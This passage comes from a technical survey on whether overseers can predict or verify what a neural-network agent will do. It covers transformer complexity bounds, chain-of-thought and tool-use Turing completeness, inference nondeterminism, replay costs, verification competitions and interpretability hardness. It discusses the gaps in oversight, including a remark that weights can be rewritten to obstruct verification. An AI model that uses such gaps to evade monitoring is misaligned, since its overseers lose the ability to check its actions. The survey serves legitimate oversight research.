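The diagonal argument doesn't prevent a replay from predicting a network's output. A forward pass can't contain a full replay of itself, because that would take more arithmetic than the pass does. If someone puts a forecast into the prompt, the network might output the opposite. Adding the forecast changes the input, though, and a replay on the new prompt would give the right answer.

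### How much one forward pass can compute

The fixed number of layers limits which problems a single pass can solve. To describe this limit, researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from their inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. A computer with enough processors working in parallel could solve any of these problems in a fixed number of rounds.

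Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through the network can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the network's numbers have about log *n* bits of precision for a text of *n* tokens. Their proof uses uniform circuits, meaning that one simple program can write out the circuit for every length. Without this condition, even a class as weak as TC⁰ would contain undecidable problems, because the circuits could have built-in answers, one for each length, that no single program could compute.

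For example, suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball. A person could find the ball by following the swaps one by one. A transformer that must answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. If TC⁰ is as weak as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can solve the problem for every length. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is this weak, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it might contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

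Deployed models use fixed precision, often 16 bits, which more than satisfies the assumption about precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, fixed precision limits a single pass to an even weaker class, whose circuits have no majority gates. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the original bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. However, these limits concern inputs of unlimited length, and every deployed model has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a real transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short.

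The bound suggests that a model cannot complete some long calculations before it writes anything down, and running a slow, step-by-step predictor of its own behaviour may be one of them. The bound does not give an overseer a quicker way to predict a network than running it.

### What a reasoning text adds

Each pass reads the tokens that earlier passes produced, so a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. With the five cups, a model could write the ball's position after every swap, and each pass would then handle only one swap.

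The 2022 bound does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that what such a model can compute depends on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the input length *n*. About log *n* steps add little. If the number of steps is proportional to *n*, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the swapping of the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

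The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved, so the text serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

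This construction uses some features that deployed models lack. It splits attention equally among only the highest-scoring positions, whereas softmax gives every position some attention. It also modifies the step that rescales vectors between layers, and its precision grows with the length of the text. Later constructions avoid some of these idealisations but introduce others. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares what has to grow when a transformer imitates a Turing machine for *t* steps. The comparison includes *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025).

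| Construction | Attention | Precision | Size of the network | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | idealised | grows like log *t* | fixed | about *t* |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* | softmax | fixed | number of weights grows slightly faster than *t* | about *t* log *t* |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | grows like *t* | fixed | exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | grows like log log *t* | depth and width grow like log *t* | about *t* |

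A deployed model's precision and size stay fixed while it runs, so no deployed model meets all the conditions of any of these proofs for unlimited *t*. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction comes closest to current practice. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for it up to a context of around 10³⁸ tokens, while similar rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

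These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search method on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly replaced their reasoning with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their reasoning failed once the text became too long. Making the failing models bigger helped, but raising their precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

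### More reasoning steps give more power

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets transformers solve new problems. For any reasonable function *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some yes-or-no problem with about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps that none can solve with about *r*(*n*) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n* steps.

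This limits overseers that are transformers of the same kind. If a transformer solves such a problem with the larger number of steps, no transformer restricted to the smaller number can predict its answer to every input, because doing so would solve the problem in too few steps. This agent therefore defeats every transformer with too few steps, while the diagonal program in the second section defeats only the predictor it was written for. The result applies only to predictors that must be right about every input, however long.

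Le and colleagues started from known simulations between transformers and Turing machines because a direct diagonal argument would be difficult. There is no natural way for one transformer to take another as input and simulate it step by step. A Turing machine can reproduce *t* reasoning steps in at most about *t*³ steps, and a transformer can reproduce *t* Turing machine steps with about *t* reasoning steps. The time-hierarchy theorem implies that Turing machines can solve more problems in time *t*⁹ than in time *t*³. Transformers with *t*⁹ reasoning steps can therefore solve more problems than those with *t*.

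The proof narrows this gap by adding filler symbols to the inputs. The number of steps allowed depends on the input's length, so padding the input lets the same number of steps fit within a stricter limit. It follows that if *r*^(1+ε) steps gave no more power than *r*, then *r*^(1+2ε) steps would give no more than *r*^(1+ε). Repeating the argument would show that *r*⁹ steps give no more power than *r*, which contradicts the first result.

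### External memory and tools

A model's context window is the longest text it can process at once. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a model with a limited window that chooses tokens deterministically can, on its own, be in only finitely many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, there are about 10^1,000,000 possible full windows. As with any program with limited memory, an overseer could in principle wait for a state to repeat, but this might take far too long.

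Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external read-write memory. Without changing the weights, he found prompts that made the combined system exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The proof requires unlimited memory and ordinary software that passes text between the model and the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) criticises this dependence on outside software and claims that existing models can do the same without external memory.

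Another way to provide memory is to enlarge the window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of bits and a window of length *s*(*n*) can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*), as long as *s*(*n*) is at least *n*. To be Turing-complete, meaning able to compute anything a Turing machine can, such a transformer needs a window that grows without limit, which deployed models don't have.

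Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims about Turing-completeness confuse a single deployed system with a family of ever larger ones. They describe a deployed system as a fixed transformer, a fixed rule for choosing tokens and a context manager, the software that decides what goes into the window when the text no longer fits. With the same transformer, the choice of context manager can greatly change what the system can compute:

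- If the manager replaces older text with a summary, as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can, the system has only a constant amount of working memory. This holds for Cui and colleagues' simple version, which has no other storage.
- If it drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one at the end of a queue, the system has working memory proportional to the length of the input.
- If it can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer computes.

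Many deployed agents can run Python, so the last case is realistic apart from the usual assumption of unlimited time and memory. An overseer may therefore learn little about such an agent from its weights. Even if the model can only pass a program from its input to the Python tool, the model and tool together can run any program. An overseer who replays only the model learns which program it will pass on, but not what that program will do.

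### Loops without a step limit

A model normally stops writing when it produces a token that marks the end of its answer. Melo and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this will happen, so developers also stop the model after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent can call the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may never end even if each call does.

An overseer can still use replay to determine what such an agent will do in its first million steps on a known input, if each step, including each tool call, has a time limit. If the agent can run any program, the limits from the third section apply to the question of whether it will ever press the button. Developers can restore the guarantee that the agent stops by limiting the outer loop as well.

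### Why a replay can differ from the original

Even when a replay is sure to end, it may not produce the same text, most familiarly because of sampling. If a model gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, two runs that sample independently will choose the same token only 52 per cent of the time. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the software can avoid this by using a fixed random seed or always picking the most probable token.

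A language model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable token and so should make the output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to affect the larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

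Graphics chips carry out many operations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Their programs for a forward pass generally keep that order from affecting the result, although many people blamed it for the variation in outputs. When Horace He and colleagues multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical down to the last bit.

They found that the main cause is the way servers combine requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides long sums into parts, and so how it rounds them. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same results, but no single user knows the whole set. This can also happen on other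 types of chip.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they gave Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

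The chance that two of these runs, picked at random, have the same full text is below 8 per cent. A tiny rounding difference grows here, despite Turing's remark about small errors in digital machines, because it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and every later pass then starts from a different text. But both versions give the same city as Feynman's birthplace. An overseer who cares about a particular fact or action may be able to predict it without reproducing every word, though sometimes the action itself will depend on a choice between almost equally probable tokens.

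He and colleagues solved the problem for their own server by rewriting three kinds of operation so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics chip, the standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with faster attention took 42.

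### Different hardware and software

Fixing the batch problem makes runs repeatable on the same hardware and software. Horace He and colleagues warn that a different chip or software version may still give different numbers. An overseer who downloads the weights and runs them on another machine may therefore get different text, even at temperature 0 with the fix in place.

The same study shows this in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and update the weights with another, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In one experiment, training without a correction for this difference went well at first and then collapsed. When the researchers made both programs give identical results, training ran smoothly without a correction.

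A company can also change an agent without changing its weights, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to every prompt or altering how its software summarises old text. An overseer who then replays the earlier version is predicting a different agent. For an exact replay, the overseer needs the weights, the software version and its settings, the hardware, the random seed and the complete text that entered the model.

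Checking a recorded run is easier than reproducing it. An overseer can give the recorded text to a copy of the model and see whether each token was the most probable one, or nearly so, given the tokens before it. Because the copy takes each token from the record instead of generating its own, a rounding difference at one token doesn't change the ones that follow. If the original run sampled tokens at random, the overseer needs the random seed to check each choice, and without it can judge only whether the choices were plausible. This check can show that a text probably came from particular weights, but only after the text has been produced.

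### What a replay costs

A replay that predicts new text takes about as much computation as the original run, because the copy needs a forward pass for every token. Merrill and Sabharwal write that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical, and a replay would have to repeat every pass.

Long texts take disproportionately more computation because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Generating 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons in every attention head, while generating 10,000 takes about 50 million. The original run makes the same comparisons, so they don't make a replay slower than the agent, but they do add to the total computation needed to run the model twice.

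A transformer can process existing text much faster than it can write new text, because it handles all the positions at once. This makes checking a record faster than producing one, but it doesn't help with prediction, because the copy must generate each new token before it can start on the next. An overseer can still finish first by using faster chips, or by starting the copy earlier if the input is already available. The time bound in the second section also doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular model.

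### Inputs that nobody has yet

When an overseer runs a copy to predict an agent that works for hours, missing input is often a bigger problem than the computation required. Like the email assistant in the first section, the agent responds to messages that nobody has when the run begins, and the copy cannot reproduce those responses until the messages arrive.

The overseer could replay the agent on guessed inputs. But if the agent will receive 20 messages and each could be any of ten, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and replaying them all at one second each would take about three trillion years. The overseer can try only a sample, which may not include the real messages.

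The agent's actions also affect its later inputs. If it asks a supplier for a discount, the next message it receives depends on the supplier. An isolated copy gets no reply unless the overseer invents one, and a copy with access to the real email account would send the request a second time. Predicting the agent exactly would therefore require predicting the supplier exactly too, and the overseer does not have the supplier's code.

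Recorded inputs can fill these gaps after the agent has finished, which is useful for investigating an accident but too late to prevent it. If the software has saved every message, tool result and random seed, the overseer can replay the run with one message changed to see what the agent would have done, at least until its next action calls for a reply that nobody recorded.

An overseer can pause a running agent each time a message arrives, run the copy on that message, and see the next action before the original takes it. If the copy uses the same random seed and identical arithmetic, the prediction will be correct. But the overseer can predict no further than the next action that needs an outside reply, and the agent has to wait while the copy runs.

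## Checking a neural network on every possible input

Replay cannot rule out an output on texts that nobody has written yet. If a network controls the button, we need to know whether any possible input would make the network press it.

An answer for a single forward pass would cover long runs too. Every pass reads some text that fits in the context window, so if no such text makes the model choose the token "press", the model will never write it, however long it runs. (This is a strict demand, because the model could not even copy the word from its prompt.)

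A language model has finitely many possible inputs, so testing them all would work in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible 100-token prompts. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered fewer than 10¹⁰⁷. The overseer therefore needs a method that uses the weights to rule out many inputs at once.

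### Units that are either on or off

Such methods are easiest to study in networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs can be any real numbers, so nobody could try them all, but a finite procedure can still check the network on all of them.

The procedure works because each unit is either on, passing its total along, or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether any input that produces this pattern also produces a forbidden output. A network with *k* units has at most 2^*k* patterns, so we can check them all to find out whether any input produces a forbidden output. With 300 units, though, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

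Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is a pattern of units that leads to a forbidden output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

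An input that makes the network misbehave is evidence that is easy to check by running the network on it again, but nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is always short for showing that no such input exists.

### Writing a logical formula as a network

The proof that the problem is so hard turns logical formulas into networks. Take four statements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each true or false, and three conditions:

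- *a* or *b* or *c* is true.
- *a* is false, or *b* is true, or *c* is false.
- *b* is false, or *c* is true, or *d* is true.

Deciding whether some assignment meets all the conditions in a list like this is a famous NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. The following network has one layer of ReLUs and takes four numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

```
def relu(z):
    return max(0, z)

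def network(a, b, c, d):
    score = 0
    for x in (a, b, c, d):
        score += relu(x - 0.5) + relu(0.5 - x)
    score -= relu(1 - a - b - c)
    score -= relu(1 - (1 - a) - b - (1 - c))
    score -= relu(1 - (1 - b) - c - d)
    return score
```

Each input adds at most 0.5 to the score, and only an input of exactly 0 or 1 adds that much. Each condition subtracts 1 if the assignment breaks it and nothing if the assignment meets it. The score can therefore reach 2 only if the inputs are a true-or-false assignment that meets every condition. Setting *b* and *c* to 1 and the others to 0 does this. If the network presses the button at a score of 2, some input makes it press if and only if the conditions have a solution. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore give a fast method for solving 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

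Guy Katz and colleagues used the same idea in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in their proof. The part of the network meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 accepted every value in between. With all the inputs at one half, the three terms of any condition add up to 1.5, so every set of conditions would have appeared to have a solution. The corrected proof also shows that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values: one positive, one negative and zero.

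### Transformers and texts of any length

Sälzer and colleagues asked the same question about transformer encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it: does a given encoder accept at least one text? Their answer depends on how long the text can be and how precisely the encoder calculates.

Whether an idealised encoder accepts any text at all is undecidable. The proof uses a puzzle in which rows of tiles must match their neighbours, a standard way to represent a computer's run with one row for each step. An encoder can use attention to compare each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the following row. It accepts a text only if all the tiles match and the last one marks the end of the run. One forward pass is enough to check a given text, but an accepted text exists only if the computation eventually stops, so a method that answered the question for every encoder would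 solve the halting problem.

| Precision | Longest text | Does any text pass? |
|---|---|---|
| exact numbers | unlimited | undecidable |
| bits grow like log *n* for *n* tokens | unlimited | undecidable |
| any computable arithmetic | fixed limit | decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
| fixed number of bits, position codes that repeat | unlimited | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| fixed number of bits, any position codes | unlimited | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

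Limiting the encoder to logarithmic precision does not help, because about log *n* bits are enough to number the positions in a text of *n* tokens, and the encoder needs little more than that to check the tiles.

A limit on length makes the question decidable, since a procedure can try every text up to that limit. The problem's difficulty depends on how we measure its size. Suppose the limit is a million tokens. The problem is NP-complete if we measure its size as a million, but NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it as the seven digits needed to write "1,000,000". NEXPTIME is like NP except that checking the evidence may take exponential time, and here even reading one proposed text takes exponentially longer than reading the limit. The first measure is more informative for a deployed model, since computers routinely process texts that fill the context window.

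With a fixed number of bits, it is decidable whether an encoder accepts any text, even without a limit on text length. An encoder with so little precision cannot distinguish all very long texts. Sälzer and colleagues show that if its position codes repeat, removing certain pieces from a sufficiently long accepted text leaves a text the encoder still accepts. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. The search is therefore finite, but it may be enormous. If the position codes can be arbitrary, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it, whether or not P equals NP.

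Deployed language models have fixed precision and a maximum length, so the undecidability theorems do not apply to a single pass. The hardness theorems may not apply exactly either. Their proofs rely on attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for softmax, which deployed models use. They also do not prove a matching lower bound for encoders with repeating position codes, the fixed-precision class closest to common practice. Finally, the theorems concern models that accept or reject a text, while a language model predicts the next token, though an overseer could count "press" as acceptance.

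### Hard problems with easy cases

These theorems describe the worst case over a whole class of networks, but an overseer usually has one trained network to check. Because the problem is NP-complete, every general method will probably be slow on some networks as they grow, but the overseer's network may not be one of them. For example, a network of any size is trivial to check if its last layer multiplies everything by zero.

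Even networks built from logical formulas can be practical to check. The annual competition for neural network verification tools includes 100 such networks, made from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools got all 100 right (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so the tools must have avoided testing most of them one by one.

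Two networks that behave identically can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to check for the same forbidden outputs. It does this by making units that previously stayed in one state switch on and off. How easily an overseer can prove something about a network's behaviour therefore depends partly on how its weights represent that behaviour. A developer could exploit this to obstruct verification, or could train the network to be easier to verify.

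### What verification tools can prove

The most successful tools first use the range of each input to calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer, through to the output. If the whole output range is safe, no input within those input ranges can produce a forbidden output. The tool has then checked infinitely many inputs with about as much computation as a few forward passes.

The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. For example, subtracting a unit's output from an identical copy always gives 0, but if each has a range of 0 to 1 and the tool treats them as unrelated, it calculates a range of −1 to 1. Better tools track how units depend on each other. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into two cases, with one unit on or off, and calculate narrower ranges for each. In the worst case, they must keep splitting until they have checked every combination of units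 being on or off.

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its creators had built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. The following results are from Ladner and colleagues:

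| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | a simulated drone remains stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | the label is the same throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 of 200 |
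| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | small pixel changes don't change the label | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem about VGG16 but just over 60 per cent of those about transformers around 2,000 times smaller. The people who proposed the transformer problems had already removed the easy ones, and had made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. This kind of selection also means the 94 per cent figure is not a success rate for neural networks in general.

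Most of the properties in the table are local. A proof that one photograph keeps its label when its pixels change slightly does not cover a different photograph. To verify that no image produces a certain label, an overseer must check a much larger region of inputs. Some problems in the competition cover a wide range of situations, such as every state of a small control system within given bounds, but the networks in those problems have only two to six inputs.

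For the sentence classifiers, too, the mathematical property differs from what an overseer wants to know. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only the small network that takes this list as input. The tools proved the property in 418 cases and refuted it in 662, but some of the counterexamples may be lists that no real sentence would produce. A proof also does not cover a paraphrase whose list falls outside the region.

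Searching all inputs can find failures that a simpler search misses. In one set of 60 problems, the designers hid counterexamples from a common method that starts with an input and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the output closer to a violation. A basic tool using this method found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The networks had about 1.7 million parameters, so the approach can work on more than toy examples.

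The tools can be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, 77 more than the winner. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but it had seven penalties on another set of problems, so these results need independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

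Rounding is a further problem, because many tools model the network in exact arithmetic, while real chips round. An output very close to the limit may be safe in the proof but forbidden on a real chip, or the reverse. The competition tests every counterexample with one fixed version of the software so that its verdicts are repeatable.

### Checking language models

No tool in the competition checked a large language model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing formal verification techniques as not readily applicable to such models. It instead derives a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, which can show that the prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

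*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model gives an acceptable response to a single prompt. The program builds a tree of possible responses, always continuing the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a separate checker tests whether it is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 70 per cent, and the unacceptable ones 20 per cent, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 70 and 80 per cent, whatever the unexplored branches contain. The program can stop at any time and still give correct bounds.

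They tested this method on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic text. It certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did, with fewer forward passes. This is an impressive result for models of that size, the smallest of which has nearly 30 times as many parameters as VGG16. But the method only makes the prediction of one run more precise. To check every input, the overseer would have to repeat it for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, and the guarantee would still depend on a checker that recognises harm correctly.

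To cover all prompts, an overseer would need a simpler description of the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using weighted automata, machines with finitely many states that assign a number to each text. Mathematicians can prove many things about such machines, but the proofs would be informative about a deployed model only if the automaton closely matched the model on every text, not just typical ones.

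### The argument that alignment cannot have a certificate

In the March 2026 preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal tries to turn these difficulties into a general impossibility result. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying aligned systems can be sound, complete and tractable (running in time polynomial in the number of parameters). Any two of these properties are possible together. The argument combines a theorem about computation with one about evidence.

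The first theorem states that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable. For ReLU networks, the proof relies on NP-completeness and assumes P ≠ NP, and for transformers that can run any program, it relies on Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed models with a fixed context window and finite precision can't run every program, so only the NP-completeness part applies to them.

The theorem is also too broad, because it covers every behavioural property that some networks have and others lack. "Outputs 1 when all inputs are 0" is such a property, and one forward pass is enough to check it. NP-completeness applies to questions that range over many inputs, like the one about pressing the button. Many definitions of alignment would raise questions of this kind.

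The second theorem holds that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. It assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, an aligned system and an unaligned one can behave identically on all of them. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it must give both systems the same verdict. To be sound, it must reject the unaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore incomplete.

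This reasoning is correct for an overseer who can only test the system. But Agarwal defines a procedure as something that receives the system itself, and an overseer who has the weights can tell two systems apart without finding an input on which they differ. In the preprint's own example, a system outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who never tries an input between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. Someone who can read θ only has to check whether it is at most 0.05, and that procedure is sound, complete and very tractable.

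If the second theorem held for procedures that read the weights, it would settle the open problem of whether P equals NP. Take the property that a ReLU network's output never exceeds some limit. This property satisfies the theorem's assumption, because two networks can agree on any finite set of tests while only one of them has it. Yet if P equals NP, Sälzer and Lange's result implies that a procedure could check the property for every ReLU network in polynomial time. The theorem would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, and an argument about untested inputs is far from enough to prove that. Agarwal explicitly claims that the second theorem would hold even if P equalled NP.

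The preprint's experiment doesn't support the second theorem either. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A simple range calculation could certify 49 per cent of the square but not 64 per cent or more, because of the loose ranges described above. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete check would need at most 529 small linear programs. That check might find the property false, since the trained network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.

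The conclusion is explicitly about open-ended or unbounded inputs, but a model with a bounded context window has finitely many possible inputs. The set of tests could include all of them, and two systems that agree on every input cannot differ in any behavioural property, so the second theorem's assumption fails. This makes little practical difference to someone limited to testing, because nobody can try 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Someone with the weights still faces the NP-completeness result, which limits methods that must work quickly on every network. That result leaves open whether a particular model could have a certificate, and a sound checker that sometimes abstains might find one.

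## Predicting behaviour from a network's internals

A certificate for one particular network would have to be based on a fact about its weights that covers many inputs. Interpretability researchers look for such facts by studying what the parts of a trained network compute, such as which units respond to a mention of the button and how those units affect the output. An overseer who understood how a network decides when to press could predict its response to a text that nobody has written yet.

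### Which limits still apply

Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from understanding a network. It rules out only a method that is always right about every program, whereas interpretability researchers study one trained network at a time, can use any fact about its structure, and usually accept an approximate answer. The theorem's proof also depends on programs that may run forever, and a forward pass always ends.

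Sometimes a network's structure guarantees its behaviour for every input. Suppose a network presses only if one particular ReLU is on, and that ReLU takes all its inputs from other ReLUs, which never output negative numbers. If all the weights leading into that ReLU are negative, and the network adds no constant, its total input can never be positive. The network therefore never presses, and an overseer can see this from a few weights without running the network.

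Trained networks are rarely this simple. If one of those weights is positive, the overseer has to know whether the unit behind it can ever outweigh the others, which depends on all the earlier layers. Deciding this for ReLU networks in general is the NP-complete problem from the previous section. Showing that a network never presses, whatever the input, requires a proof that covers all inputs, however well an explanation fits the inputs already examined. And if the agent can run programs with its tools, understanding the network is not enough to predict what those programs will do.

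### Explaining a single decision

An overseer can find out by replay what a network does with a known input. The reason for the decision is more useful, because it may apply to other inputs too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find such reasons. They considered models that take a list of yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no decision, such as software that accepts or rejects papers for a journal, and asked four questions about them:

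- *Smallest change*: would changing at most *k* features reverse the decision?
- *Checking a reason*: do certain features guarantee the decision whatever the others are? For example, the software might reject every paper that has more than ten pages and a small font.
- *Shortest reason*: is there a set of at most *k* features that guarantees the decision?
- *Counting*: if we fix some features, how many combinations of the others lead to acceptance?

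They compared networks with hidden layers of ReLUs to two simpler kinds of model. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and a perceptron compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. "Fast" in the table means that a polynomial-time method exists.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
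| Checking a reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Shortest reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that an NP-complete one has no solution. #P contains the problems of counting solutions to NP problems, and Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in both classes are harder than any in NP.

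In a perceptron, the smallest change that alters the decision is easy to find because each feature contributes separately to the total. It is enough to reverse the *k* features that contribute most to the decision and check whether the decision changes. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

Approximate counting is easier than exact counting, but it is still hard for rare behaviour, which is often what an overseer worries about most. An overseer can estimate the proportion of inputs that make a network press to within about one percentage point by running it on 10,000 random inputs. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10 per cent of the true number of such inputs is much harder. That estimate would be zero if no input makes the network press and above zero if even one does, so it would settle the NP-complete question of whether any input does.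 Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee such estimates for all networks with hidden layers, although one exists for perceptrons.

All these results describe the worst case. They fit the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, but Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their questions capture everything people mean by interpretability.

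### Finding the part of a network behind a decision

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, here meaning a small set of connected neurons (units) that is responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this search. One of them, the bounded local sufficient circuit problem, asks:

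> Given a network M, an input *x* and a number *u*, does M contain a circuit of at most *u* neurons that still gives M's original output on *x* after we delete all the other neurons?

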